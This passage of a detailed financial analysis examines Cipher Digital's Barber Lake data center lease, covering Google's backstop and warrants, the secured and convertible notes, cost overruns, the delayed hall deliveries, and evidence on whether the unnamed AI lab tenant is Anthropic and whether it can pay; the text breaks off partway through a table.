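If Fluidstack defaults and Google pays the termination fee instead of taking over the lease, a separate financial support agreement requires the money to go straight to an account for Cipher's lenders. Cipher Compute's *Indenture* (2025), the contract between the Cipher subsidiary that issued the notes and its noteholders, requires the subsidiary to use the entire fee to repay the notes, so Cipher's shareholders would benefit only through the reduction in the company's debt.

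Google raised the limit of its backstop from $1.4 billion to $1.73 billion in November 2025, when Fluidstack took the rest of the site. Cipher borrowed in the same two steps, $1.4 billion and then $333 million, because the indenture allowed debt for an expansion only up to the amount a backstop covered. The limit therefore matches the original debt almost exactly but is only about 45% of the first-term rent, so the backstop protects the lenders much better than it protects Cipher.

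The limit probably also shrinks over time. Cipher has withheld the schedule of termination fees, but the repayment schedule in the indenture gives a good idea of it. Repayments on the first $1.4 billion start at a rate of about $122 million a year and rise by 3% on each anniversary of the lease. The schedule covers only a little over five years. If the repayments kept growing at that rate, though, they would add up to $1.4 billion in exactly ten years:

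$122.124 million × (1.03^10 − 1) / 0.03 = $1,400 million

So each year's repayment looks like a fixed share of that year's rent, about 47% on the original 168 MW. (This is also good evidence that the rent escalator is a flat 3%.) For notes that pay for an expansion, the indenture ties any increase in repayments to the decline in the amount backstopped. Google's maximum fee therefore probably falls in step with the repayment schedule. The figures in the table rest on that assumption, and on the extra $333 million following the same pattern.

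| Time since the lease began | Rent still due from Fluidstack | Estimated limit of Google's fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $3.83 billion | $1.73 billion |
| 4 years | $2.43 billion | $1.10 billion |
| 6 years | $1.67 billion | $0.76 billion |
| 8 years | $0.86 billion | $0.39 billion |
| 10 years | nothing | nothing |

If Fluidstack failed just after the sixth year and Google chose to pay, the lenders would receive up to about $760 million, against $1.67 billion of unpaid rent. Under the agreement between Cipher, Fluidstack and Google, the payment would also release Fluidstack from the lease, so Cipher couldn't pursue it for the other $910 million. Google would also receive its stake in the site, which would be about a third if Barber Lake had cost $2.3 billion in total.

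If Fluidstack collapsed soon after delivery, with less than half of its computers installed, a fee of $1.73 billion could repay Cipher's lenders in full and give Google about three quarters of Barber Lake. Cipher may ask for less than the maximum fee and give up a smaller stake, but it would still owe its lenders the difference.

If Google has to take over the lease instead, it can still leave early, on terms Cipher has withheld. But Cipher says the backstop has a fixed limit, so leaving early would probably cost Google no more than the fee.

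Google's promise doesn't cover a failure by Cipher. If Cipher never finishes the building, Fluidstack owes no rent, so Google has nothing to cover. The lenders have a completion guarantee for that risk, in which Cipher's parent company promises to supply whatever money the project still needs, as Cipher Mining disclosed in November 2025. Google can also end the recognition agreement if Cipher made a seriously false statement in it and doesn't fix the problem within ten business days.

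### What Google received

In return, Google got warrants to buy 24,178,576 Cipher shares, equal to about 5.4% of the company when the parties signed, at one cent each. Buying all of them would cost Google about $242,000, so the shares are practically free.

Cipher also guaranteed a minimum value for the warrants. If the shares are worth less than $435 million on the business day before the exercise period begins, Cipher has to make up the difference in shares, cash or both. The minimum was $430 million until Cipher Mining and Google revised the warrants in November 2025. Google added $333 million to its backstop and received only $5 million more in guaranteed value.

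Cipher owes a top-up if its share price is below about $17.99 on the test date. The shares closed at $22.45 on June 5, 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Cipher Mining Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), which also carries later prices. At that price, Google's Cipher shares were worth about $543 million, well above the minimum. By September 29, the price had fallen to $16.72, according to Google Finance's *Cipher Digital Inc*, and Google's shares were worth about $404 million. If the test had been that day, Cipher would have owed about $31 million, or roughly 1.8 million extra shares.

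The shortfall could be much larger if the share price has fallen further. International Business Times valued Cipher at about $3 billion after the third-quarter results, while Google Finance had it at $6.93 billion in late September. With the same number of shares, $3 billion would mean a price of about $7.20 and a top-up of roughly $260 million. The $3 billion figure may be wrong, because the shares would have had to lose more than half their value in five weeks. The lower the share price, the more shares Cipher has to give away to cover each dollar of the shortfall.

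Cipher's summary of the warrant agreement doesn't say when the exercise period begins, and there is no public sign of a top-up yet. The period probably begins around or after the opening of the first halls. Google pledged the warrants to the noteholders until the Fluidstack lease commences, and it would be odd if Google could exercise them before then. Cipher was also still recording changes in the warrants' value in the third quarter of 2026.

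Those changes can outweigh the rest of its results. *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* (Reiner, 2026) says Cipher reported a $31.6 million profit for that quarter, including a $127.2 million gain on Google's warrants. Without the gain, it would have lost about $96 million. The gain must have come from a fall in the warrants' value, not a rise as Reiner says, because Cipher counts the warrants as a liability. OpenCapital puts that liability at $525 million at the end of 2025.

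Google's support was expensive. The $435 million minimum is a quarter of the backstop's limit. To recover that through lower interest alone, Cipher would have to save roughly six percentage points a year over the life of the notes, meaning it would otherwise have paid about 13%. A risky borrower could pay that rate, but the main benefit was probably that Cipher could borrow so much against a startup's lease at all.

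### The notes due in 2030

The noteholders have first claim on almost all the assets of Cipher Compute and the subsidiary that owns Barber Lake, including the building and the Fluidstack lease. The claim also covers property those companies acquire later, so it probably includes the lab's commitment. Until the lease begins, the noteholders also have a claim on Google's warrants. The warrants are weak protection against construction trouble, because Cipher's share price would probably fall if the company couldn't finish the building.

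Cipher must also make reasonable efforts to set up a "lockbox" for Fluidstack's income from the site. Fluidstack's customer there would pay into an account, and the money could go only to Cipher's subsidiaries or, after a default on the notes, to the lenders' agent, so Fluidstack couldn't spend it on other projects first. The indenture refers to a single customer, so Fluidstack may depend on one company for all its income from Barber Lake.

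Cipher's subsidiaries must use the rent first for operating expenses, then for interest and repayments on the notes. Apart from some allowances, such as those for taxes, they can send the parent company only what remains. The tenant's electricity payments can go directly to the power companies.

Net operating income in the first full year is estimated at $270 million to $290 million. Interest would take about $121 million of that, and scheduled repayments about $151 million if the extra notes follow the same pattern as the first $1.4 billion, leaving $20 million at most. Every six months, Cipher must offer to use half of any excess cash to buy back notes at face value. It may keep the money if noteholders refuse.

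If the rent is late, Cipher can draw on a reserve account to pay interest and repayments on its notes. The reserve started at $210 million for the first notes. After construction, it can fall to $110 million plus a proportionate amount for the extra notes, which would total about $136 million, or roughly six months of interest and repayments. Cipher may need some of it early on, because repayments begin to accrue when the lease commences. If that happens when the first hall opens, they will accrue before other halls earn any rent.

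The debt should get easier to service as the rent rises and the interest falls. But by the time the notes mature on November 15, 2030, Cipher will have repaid only about $630 million through scheduled payments. It will still owe about $1.1 billion, with roughly six years left on the Fluidstack lease.

### How a 20-year lease could help with refinancing

If Cipher refinances the remaining $1.1 billion in 2030, rent from the Fluidstack lease could repay the new loan by late 2036, since the original schedule would take ten years to repay everything. Cipher therefore doesn't strictly need the lab's rent to refinance. But with the follow-on lease, it could spread repayment over as many as sixteen years and keep more of its income in the meantime.

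The difference could be large. This table assumes a loan of $1.1 billion at the present 7.125%, with equal payments at the end of each year:

| | Repaid over 6 years | Repaid over 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment each year | $232 million | $117 million |
| Total interest | $290 million | $780 million |
| Net operating income in the fifth lease year, divided by the payment | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2.6 to 2.8 |

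The longer loan would free about $115 million a year until 2036 but cost much more in total interest. Or Cipher could keep paying $232 million a year and borrow about $2.2 billion over sixteen years. After repaying the notes, it would have another $1.1 billion for new data centers. Cipher has several sites to build, so the extra money could be worth more to it than a slightly lower interest rate.

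But a lender would have to trust the lab. On the sixteen-year loan, Cipher would still owe about $820 million when Fluidstack's term ends, nearly three quarters of the amount borrowed. Google's fee would have fallen to nothing by then. A lender that doubted the lab's credit, or couldn't see the terms of its lease, might ignore the second decade and insist on repayment by 2036. Even a more confident lender would probably want to be repaid a few years before 2046, in case the lab ran into trouble near the end. It might also hold back cash for refitting the building.

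In the recognition agreement, Google promised to cooperate with reasonable requests from Cipher's lenders and to sign the financial support agreement they need. A lender making the new loan in 2030 could therefore probably get the same protection for the rest of the Fluidstack lease, initially up to an estimated $1.1 billion.

Cipher could try to refinance sooner, but before November 15, 2027, it would generally have to compensate noteholders for most of the interest they would have earned up to that date. After that, it can redeem the notes at set prices. By late 2027 the building should also have been open for several months, so a new lender wouldn't have to worry about construction. This may be the first good opportunity to use the longer lease to refinance, if interest rates are favorable.

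Until Cipher repays the notes, it can't use the lab's commitment to borrow much more against Barber Lake. Once the lease begins, the indenture allows general borrowing of up to half of the site's latest annual net operating income, or about $140 million. Debt under this allowance can share the noteholders' claim, or benefit from Google's support, only to the extent that it replaces notes Cipher has redeemed or bought back.

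Cipher needs consent from holders of at least 75% of the notes to change the Fluidstack lease or Google's agreements in a way that materially harms noteholders. Cipher itself makes that judgment in good faith, so it may not have needed a vote on the September 2026 amendment. The hall-by-hall schedule could delay some rent, but the lab's commitment makes the noteholders' collateral more valuable, so Cipher could reasonably argue that the amendment left them better off.

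### Google and the second decade

The recognition agreement ends with the Fluidstack lease, and no other published agreement extends Google's backstop to the lab's rent. Cipher has not announced any agreement by Google in September 2026 to support the lab's lease, though it would have had strong reason to announce one.

Cipher probably didn't lose any valuable protection by replacing Fluidstack with the lab. If Fluidstack had used its options to stay, the recognition agreement might have continued into the second decade. But Google would no longer have had to take over the lease, and its termination fee would probably have been zero. The $5.2 billion would have depended on Fluidstack's credit alone, and now it depends on the lab's.

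## The unnamed AI lab and its ability to pay

Cipher Digital's announcements do not name the lab, and Asianet Newsable still described it as undisclosed a few days after the extension. It is very probably Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, but the evidence is circumstantial. Much of it concerns who will use Barber Lake during Fluidstack's term, and that company may not be the one that has agreed to rent the building in 2036.

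### The Colorado City water pledge

On September 14, eleven days before the extension, Cipher Digital, Fluidstack and Anthropic together pledged $10 million to repair Colorado City's water system, which has had chronic outages. In July, thunderstorms knocked out both the power and the backup generators at a pumping station for the city's wells, and taps ran dry, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Data Center, AI Companies Pay to Upgrade Colorado City's Water System* (2026). Residents went without reliable water for days.

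The $10 million will pay for more water storage, new valves and other repairs that the city has asked for. It will go through a new nonprofit that the companies will run with city leaders. The companies said Barber Lake has its own water supply and draws nothing from the city's system. Mayor Ruben Hurt has also said the data center is not a city water customer. The sum equals about ten days of the site's average rent.

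The pledge shows that Anthropic has some interest in Barber Lake. It would otherwise have little reason to pay for valves in a small West Texas town, and its head of economic development, Ryan Wilson, spoke of "communities that host AI infrastructure". But the companies did not explain what Anthropic does at the site or mention a lease.

### Who will use the building now

San Angelo LIVE! names Anthropic as the site's AI user, with Google's AI chips, called TPUs, running Anthropic's models. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) listed Barber Lake among five sites that developers financed for Anthropic's use. Anthropic leases the capacity from Fluidstack, which leases the buildings from their owners.

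In July 2026, Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, marked Anthropic's connection to Barber Lake as speculation. Among the sites that also appear on Epoch AI's list, Lockwood marked only River Bend in Louisiana as confirmed.

The first batch of TPUs that Anthropic is leasing will draw nearly 1,000 MW and go to four data centers, including River Bend, according to newmoney's *Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report. River Bend, Barber Lake and two other sites on Epoch AI's list add up to 998 MW. Replacing Barber Lake with the list's fifth site would raise the total to 1,221 MW. This rough check supports Epoch AI's list but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that the list has the right five sites.

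Anthropic's plans are also consistent with it being the unnamed lab. In November 2025, it announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure with Fluidstack, including data centers in Texas and New York. *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers* (O'Brien, 2025) noted that the company did not give their exact locations. Fluidstack took the rest of Barber Lake that month. But Fluidstack also had a lease at Abernathy, in Hale County, so the announcement alone could have referred to that site instead.

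Together, these items make it almost certain that Anthropic will be the building's user during Fluidstack's term.

### From present user to future tenant

The cost-sharing agreement suggests that the lab that will use the building in the second decade is also its present user. The lab agreed with Cipher and Fluidstack on who pays for changes to the building, which is still under construction. Cipher attributed those changes partly to "the continued evolution of tenant requirements". If Anthropic is Fluidstack's customer there, it would be strange for a different lab to agree to help pay for changes that suit a competitor, ten years before moving in itself.

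Anthropic has also made very similar deals elsewhere. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* describes a 20-year lease that Anthropic signed directly with TeraWulf for 401 MW in Kentucky. Riot Platforms, another bitcoin miner, agreed to lease Anthropic 191 MW for 20 years, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026). So shortly before Cipher announced its extension, Anthropic was willing to deal directly with former miners and to commit to rent into the 2040s. In November, newmoney named Cipher, TeraWulf and Hut 8 as former miners that Anthropic works with to build faster, but did not mention the follow-on lease.

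Published accounts of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus do not settle whether Anthropic is the unnamed lab. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the computing contracts that Anthropic named, and neither Cipher nor Fluidstack appears. But the smallest contract listed is worth about $20 billion, and Anthropic mentioned other deals without describing them, which could easily include a $5.2 billion lease.

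The dates do not help much either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed commitments through 2045, while the follow-on lease should end in late 2046 or early 2047. But the TeraWulf lease also runs past 2045, so the 2045 date does not rule out Barber Lake.

If the lab is Anthropic, it is odd that Cipher did not name it. TeraWulf named Anthropic when it announced its lease, and Cipher's chief executive was due to share a stage with an Anthropic manager in Colorado City less than two weeks before the extension. Cipher may be bound by a confidentiality clause, or the lab may not be Anthropic. The cost-sharing agreement still makes Anthropic by far the most likely candidate.

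### Why a lab would lease directly

Anthropic has given reasons for controlling more of its own computing, though none refer to Barber Lake. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and daily operation of a data center, and Anthropic leases the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and distribute its models while developing competing ones. In a draft prospectus, it warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports.

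Cost is another documented reason. The Financial Times estimated that Anthropic's leased TPUs will cost about $7 billion a year per gigawatt (1,000 MW), according to newmoney. At the price of Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, a gigawatt of computing would cost about $30 billion a year, but that price includes the building and electricity. Adding Barber Lake's average rent during Fluidstack's term (about $1.9 billion per gigawatt) and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (about $0.6 billion) would bring the annual TPU cost to just under $10 billion per gigawatt, before staff and maintenance.

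This explains why Anthropic would move away from cloud companies, but not why it would bypass Fluidstack, which already rents River Bend on Anthropic's behalf. We can only infer why it would do that. Fluidstack presumably earns a margin on the rent, which a lab with enough experienced staff could save. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been hiring such people to lead its data center work.

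Being able to stay at Barber Lake may matter more to the lab than the margin. The options to stay after 2036 belonged to Fluidstack. Unless the lab had renewal rights in its own contract with Fluidstack, Fluidstack could have given up the building, charged the lab more or rented it to a competitor. With a direct lease, the lab can stay even if Fluidstack changes its plans or goes out of business.

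Anthropic would initially have found it hard to rent the building directly. Epoch AI puts its annualized revenue at under $9 billion in November 2025, and it had no strong credit rating. Fluidstack had Google's backstop, which made lenders willing to finance construction. A year later, Anthropic's own promise to pay rent was worth much more, but landlords still wanted additional backing. TeraWulf expects "investment-grade credit support" for Anthropic's rent in Kentucky, meaning that a financially stronger party will back it. Anthropic had discussed a guarantee from Google for its direct leases, according to a June 2026 Reuters brief carried by 93.5 The Lloyd.

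Leasing directly also has a drawback for the lab, which has to coordinate separate contracts with developers, chip lessors and power suppliers and make some payments before the computers are working. Anthropic called this a structural timing and liquidity risk in its prospectus, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The risk should be smaller at Barber Lake in 2036, because the building will have been running for ten years.

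### Why a lab would want the building in 2036

The lab has not publicly explained why it wanted the second decade. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA, and it has acted as if it expects compute to stay scarce. Its Kentucky lease has two five-year renewal options, which could keep it there for 30 years. In August 2026, it set up a company with the investors Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC to build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under what Macquarie (2026) called "long-term agreements".

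The rest is also inference. A lab leasing space for 2036 is mostly securing a grid connection and a building, since it will replace the computers several times. Anthropic's TPU leases last five years, so four consecutive leases would fit within the 20 years at Barber Lake. If power is still scarce in 2036, a live 300 MW connection will be valuable whatever chips people use.

The lab may also have committed to the second decade to get something it wanted now. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish data centers faster, because every server it switches on sooner could be very profitable. A lab in that position cares a lot about what the building can do in 2027. It would owe no rent for the second decade until 2036, but promising that rent now could persuade the landlord to accept late design changes.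 The lab's share of the construction costs also gives it a reason to keep using what it paid for.

### How large the rent is for an AI company

Besides rent of roughly $449 million to $586 million a year, the lab will have to pay for computers and electricity. Filling 207 MW with TPUs would cost about $1.5 billion a year, based on the Financial Times's estimate of TPU costs, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $130 million. The lab therefore needs around $2 billion a year to use the building, if chips cost about what they do now.

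Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). A lab with the same ratio would need about $3.5 billion of annual revenue to support Barber Lake alone, and Anthropic already takes in that much in less than three weeks.

The table compares the lab's first-year rent with Anthropic's finances in late 2026. The quarterly figures are multiplied by four.

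| Anthropic | Amount per year | First-year rent as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67 billion | 0.7% |
| Computing costs | $40 billion | 1.1% |
| Commitments due within 12 months | nearly $70 billion | 0.6% |
| Average commitments to the end of 2030 | about $110 billion | 0.4% |

Barber Lake's rent would therefore be a minor expense for Anthropic and is very unlikely to cause a default on its own. The danger for Cipher is that the lab could fail because of its other commitments.

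### The case for confidence

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, and a private share sale at the same time raised $26 billion. Before the listing, the company expected to hold $213 billion in cash and investments once it was complete, newmoney reports. That is about 40 times the lab's total rent for the second decade.

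Anthropic's revenue also grew about 14-fold from a year earlier, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). An accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year. Anthropic recorded the charge because notes it had issued, which investors can exchange for shares, became more valuable as the company did.

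Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running Claude for paying customers, or 66 cents after marketing and payments to partners. Most of Anthropic's computing goes into research, training and internal use. In a crisis, it could spend less on these and still serve its customers, although its models might then fall behind.

Anthropic can also cancel one of its largest contracts with 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027. The contract, with SpaceX, could cost up to $120.5 billion.

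### The case for doubt

As of November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend between $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion, almost all of it on data centers, electricity and computing. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That averages well over one and a half times its current annual revenue each year, so the company has to keep growing quickly to meet its obligations. It can't easily cut back if growth slows. CNA reports that when its commitments stood at $518 billion, about 80% was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

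The company's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion six months later, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Tony Trzcinka, a bond fund manager quoted there, said the company had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations".

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) gave Anthropic a BB+ rating in June 2026, one step below investment grade. The outlook was positive, but KBRA had only limited financial information, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. Bond investors expect the three largest agencies to give a similar rating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to reach investment grade eventually. About half of the commitments fall after 2030, which gives the company some time to show steadier profits, according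 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

Some of Anthropic's financing would become more expensive if its revenue fell short. It can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, to cover lease payments. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet agreed revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

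### What lenders' prices imply

A $35 billion chip financing from 2026 gives some idea of how risky investors think Anthropic is. Epoch AI reports that investors charged 8.5% on the notes Broadcom did not support, against 5.75% on most of the notes it did. If the whole difference compensates investors for the risk of default, and a default would wipe out the unsupported notes, they would break even if the chance of default were about 2.5% a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have a 23% chance of defaulting within ten years and 40% within twenty.

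This is a crude estimate. The real chance could be lower, because investors also demand extra return for uncertainty, or higher, if they expected to recover part of their money. The notes fund five years of chip leases, so they provide little direct evidence about the 2040s. Still, the earlier valuation's 20% chance that the lab pays nothing does not look too pessimistic.

The interest rates are also a guide to the discount rate for the lab's rent. At 8.5%, the second decade's rent would be worth about $1.5 billion today, before running costs. Hindustan Times reports that some of Anthropic's junior debt has since traded at yields above 10%. Discounting at those yields would put the rent's value below the earlier estimate of $1.2 billion.

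If the lab failed, Cipher would probably have to find a new tenant at a bad time. A lab that gets into trouble while data centers are scarce would try to keep a cheap lease, or a buyer of its business might take over the lease. The lab is more likely to abandon Barber Lake if demand for AI computing has collapsed, and then other tenants would probably pay much less for the site.

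## Cost overruns and the new delivery schedule

The cost of building Barber Lake has risen from a planned $10.4 million to $13 million per megawatt of critical IT load, according to a *Cipher Digital Aktie* article from November 25, 2026. The increase adds about $540 million, bringing the total for the site to roughly $2.7 billion. Most of the halls will also open later than Cipher expected in August, some by as much as six months.

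### How change orders raise costs

A landlord and tenant normally agree on a design before construction starts. If the tenant later wants something different, they sign a change order, which alters the design and usually the price and schedule. For example, if the tenant decides to install computers that draw more power per rack, the hall may need heavier electrical equipment, along with larger pipes and more pumps to remove the extra heat. Engineers then have to redraw the plans, and the builder may have to remove finished work.

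Late changes are usually the most expensive. By August 2026, Cipher had secured all the equipment for Barber Lake, so any later redesign may have meant modifying or replacing things it had bought. Changes can also cause delays. In StatementDog's transcript of the August call, *Cipher Digital Inc (CIFR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Page told investors that the company plans projects backward from the items that take longest to arrive. If a change order adds an item with a longer wait, everything that depends on that item is delayed.

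Cipher Digital linked the new schedule to change orders but hasn't said what the tenants changed. A switch to different chips is an obvious guess. 金融界 puts the change orders at about $409 million and also attributes the overrun to inflation, labor costs and changes in the scope of the work.

Page admitted in November that Cipher and its tenants had signed their early leases before the designs were clear, because they wanted to move fast. The investment bank Northland blamed both the rush to sign a first lease and Cipher's "relatively aggressive" cost estimates, as Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan Calls CIFR Stock ‘Substantially Undervalued’ Amid Fresh Price Target Cuts* reports. Both explanations are probably right. The tenants asked for changes, but Cipher had also promised a price before the building was fully designed.

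### Who pays

The September agreements divide any spending above the original budget as follows:

- Cipher bears the first $359.3 million.
- The tenant repays 50% of anything beyond that, over the combined twenty years of the two leases.
- The repayments are additional rent, and they include a contracted rate of return for Cipher.

Cipher must initially fund the whole overrun, including the tenant's half of any amount above the $359.3 million threshold. If the overrun were $600 million, $240.7 million would be above the threshold. The tenant would repay half of that, about $120 million, plus the return. Cipher would bear the remaining cost of about $480 million.

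| Total overrun | Tenant repays, before the return | Cipher bears | Cipher's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | nothing | $300 million | 100% |
| $600 million | $120 million | $480 million | 80% |
| $720 million | $180 million | $540 million | 75% |
| $1 billion | $320 million | $680 million | 68% |

Cipher has not disclosed the rate of return. At a 10% return with equal annual payments, the tenant in the $600 million example would pay about $14 million a year, or $283 million in all. The early payments would mostly cover the return, so when Fluidstack leaves after ten years, the lab would still have to repay about 72% of the $120 million. Cipher therefore depends on the lab's credit to recover part of its construction costs.

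The true overrun is probably closer to $720 million than to $600 million. If the $13 million per megawatt is Cipher's cost after subtracting the tenant's share, Cipher is bearing about $540 million, and the formula gives a total of roughly $720 million. 金融界 reports that the cost-sharing will bring in about $500 million of extra revenue over twenty years, which would be a plausible return of about 12% a year on a tenant share of $180 million. If the $13 million included the tenant's share, the return would have to be well over 20%.

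According to 金融界, the tenants reimburse about $50 million of the $409 million in change orders, which leaves Cipher to pay the remaining $359 million. This doesn't quite match the formula, under which the tenants would repay only half of that $50 million. The $50 million may be a separate payment, or 金融界 may have simplified the formula.

The $359.3 million alone comes to $1.74 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or $1.2 million per megawatt of gross capacity. It is about 17% of the original budget of roughly $2.15 billion and slightly more than Fluidstack's first full year of rent.

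Cipher got better terms at Black Pearl, where Amazon agreed to cover construction costs above $9.5 million per megawatt of critical IT load, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cipher Digital Shares Surge 11.25%* (2026). Barber Lake has no announced limit on Cipher's spending. If the last halls cost another $100 million more than expected, Cipher will bear $50 million of it. The even split at least gives both sides a reason to avoid further changes.

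### The effect on yield on cost

Yield on cost is a project's steady annual net operating income divided by what it cost to build. A building that costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year has a yield of 15%. The measure leaves out interest, so a developer makes money only if the yield is comfortably above its borrowing rate.

Barber Lake should earn an average of $310 million to $330 million a year during Fluidstack's term. On the original budget, that is a yield of about 15%. Adding $359.3 million to the cost, with no extra rent, would lower it to about 13%.

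Cipher's chief financial officer, Greg Mumford, gave investors a similar comparison in November, according to 金融界. The original yield in this table is an estimate, and the other two are Mumford's:

| | Cost per MW of critical IT load | Cost of the whole site | Yield on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | $10.4 million | about $2.15 billion | about 15% |
| Without the September agreements | $12.3 million | about $2.55 billion | about 13% |
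| With the September agreements | about $13 million | about $2.7 billion | about 15% |

By this account, the building would have gone well over budget even without the extension, and the agreements added only about $130 million to Cipher's own spending. Mumford called the added spending an incremental investment in return for a much more valuable contract.

The recovery to 15% probably depends on rent that Cipher won't receive until after 2036. The $500 million of additional rent averages $25 million a year. If we add that to the income from Fluidstack's ten years and divide by the higher cost, the yield is 12% to 13%. If we average the income over all twenty years instead, the yield is about 15%, because the lab's rent is much higher than Fluidstack's. Cipher's forecast of average annual net operating income for the three campuses rose from $793 million in August to $864 million in November,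 which is close to the increase that the longer averaging period and the additional rent would produce.

The agreements don't seem to have raised Cipher's return over the next ten years. A yield of 12% to 13% is still well above the 7.125% interest on the secured notes, but it leaves Cipher less room for further problems than the 15% yield would.

### The new schedule

Cipher kept to its original target for the first phase until a few weeks before it was due:

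| Date of the statement | What Cipher expected |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The 168 MW facility ready by September 2026 |
| November 2025 | A second phase of 39 MW ready by January 2027 |
| August 4, 2026 | The first phase ready in September, with rent from October |
| September 25, 2026 | Halls ready from the fourth quarter of 2026 through the first quarter of 2027 |
| November 2, 2026 | Halls 1 and 2 in the fourth quarter, halls 3 to 5 in the first |

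On the August call, Page said the tenant had already moved into part of the building and was installing network racks. In mid-September, IBTimes Australia, citing Cipher's timeline, wrote that the halls would become "rack-ready" between September 2026 and February 2027. About ten days later, the schedule no longer included the September deliveries.

If the five halls are similar in size, the first phase included four of them. Two of those have slipped from September to the last quarter of 2026, and the other two to the first quarter of 2027. The fifth hall was always due around January, so it may not be late.

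Because of the delay, Cipher stands to receive between $50 million and $110 million less rent from Barber Lake by the end of March 2027. Under the August plan, it would have earned about $146 million by then, assuming that the second phase began paying in February. It will earn about $95 million if the first two halls open at the start of December and the other three at the start of January, or about $33 million if each group opens at the very end of its quarter. Meanwhile, interest on the secured notes costs Cipher about $10 million a month.

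On November 25, *Cipher Digital Aktie* described the first halls as not yet open. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Cipher had delivered a hall or that Fluidstack had begun paying rent. Under the amended schedule, Cipher has until the end of December to deliver one.

### From "fully funded" to new borrowing

In August, Mumford said that Cipher's three project financings fully covered its construction obligations. The company had $870 million in cash and bitcoin that it was free to spend, and he added that "we do not expect to require additional equity". Asked about inflation, Page said the budgets had reserves for it but conceded that spending was "running at the contingency level", which meant that inflation had already used up those reserves.

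Seven weeks later, Cipher agreed to bear the $359.3 million. On October 13, less than three weeks after agreeing, it proposed to sell $850 million of convertible notes. Other than paying for a hedge, the first use it listed for the money was an additional equity investment in Barber Lake. IBTimes Australia's *Cipher Digital Shares Fall After Company Proposes $850 Million Zero-Coupon Convertible Notes* reports that the shares were down about 16.5% that morning.

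The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, because they use "equity" in different senses. Mumford used it to mean selling new Cipher shares, while in the October announcement, it meant money the parent company puts into its Barber Lake subsidiary. Mumford also based his statement on "current forecast" and said that large new leases might require more equity later. But an investor who heard in August that the projects were fully funded would not have expected Barber Lake to need hundreds of millions of dollars more by October. Cipher has not said when it learned how large the change orders would be.

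Cipher could have paid the $359.3 million from its own funds, but that would have used about two fifths of the August total. By September 30, its unrestricted cash had fallen to $656 million, which would not cover the overrun if it is about $720 million and Cipher has to advance the tenant's share too.

Asianet Newsable's *Cipher Digital Prices $850M Zero-Coupon Convertible Notes* reports that the notes brought in about $835 million after fees, of which $89.7 million paid for the hedge. That left about $745 million for Barber Lake, other data centers, new sites and general purposes. Cipher hasn't allocated the money among these uses, but Barber Lake alone could take nearly all of it. After the third-quarter results, JPMorgan analyst Richard Choe considered Cipher's current development fully funded again.

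### How the convertible notes work

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Cipher Digital (2026) set the rate at 65.3211 shares per $1,000 of notes, or about $15.31 a share, which was 35% above the October 13 closing price of $11.34. If the shares are worth $20 when the notes mature in November 2032, a holder can convert $1,000 of notes into shares worth about $1,306. If they are worth $10, the holder takes back the $1,000.

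Investors accept no interest on the notes because of this chance of a gain. Borrowing $850 million at the 7.125% that Cipher pays on Barber Lake's secured notes would cost about $61 million a year. Converting all the notes into shares would dilute existing shareholders, leaving each of their shares as a smaller part of the company. It would create about 55.5 million shares, roughly 13% of the number that existed in late September. Cipher can choose to pay holders in cash instead.

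To limit the dilution, Cipher bought a capped call from banks. This is an option that pays Cipher when its share price rises above one level, but no more once the price reaches a higher one. The cap is $28.35. The lower level is normally the conversion price, and the table assumes that it is here:

| Share price at conversion | Noteholders' gain | Capped call pays Cipher | Cost left for shareholders |
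|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
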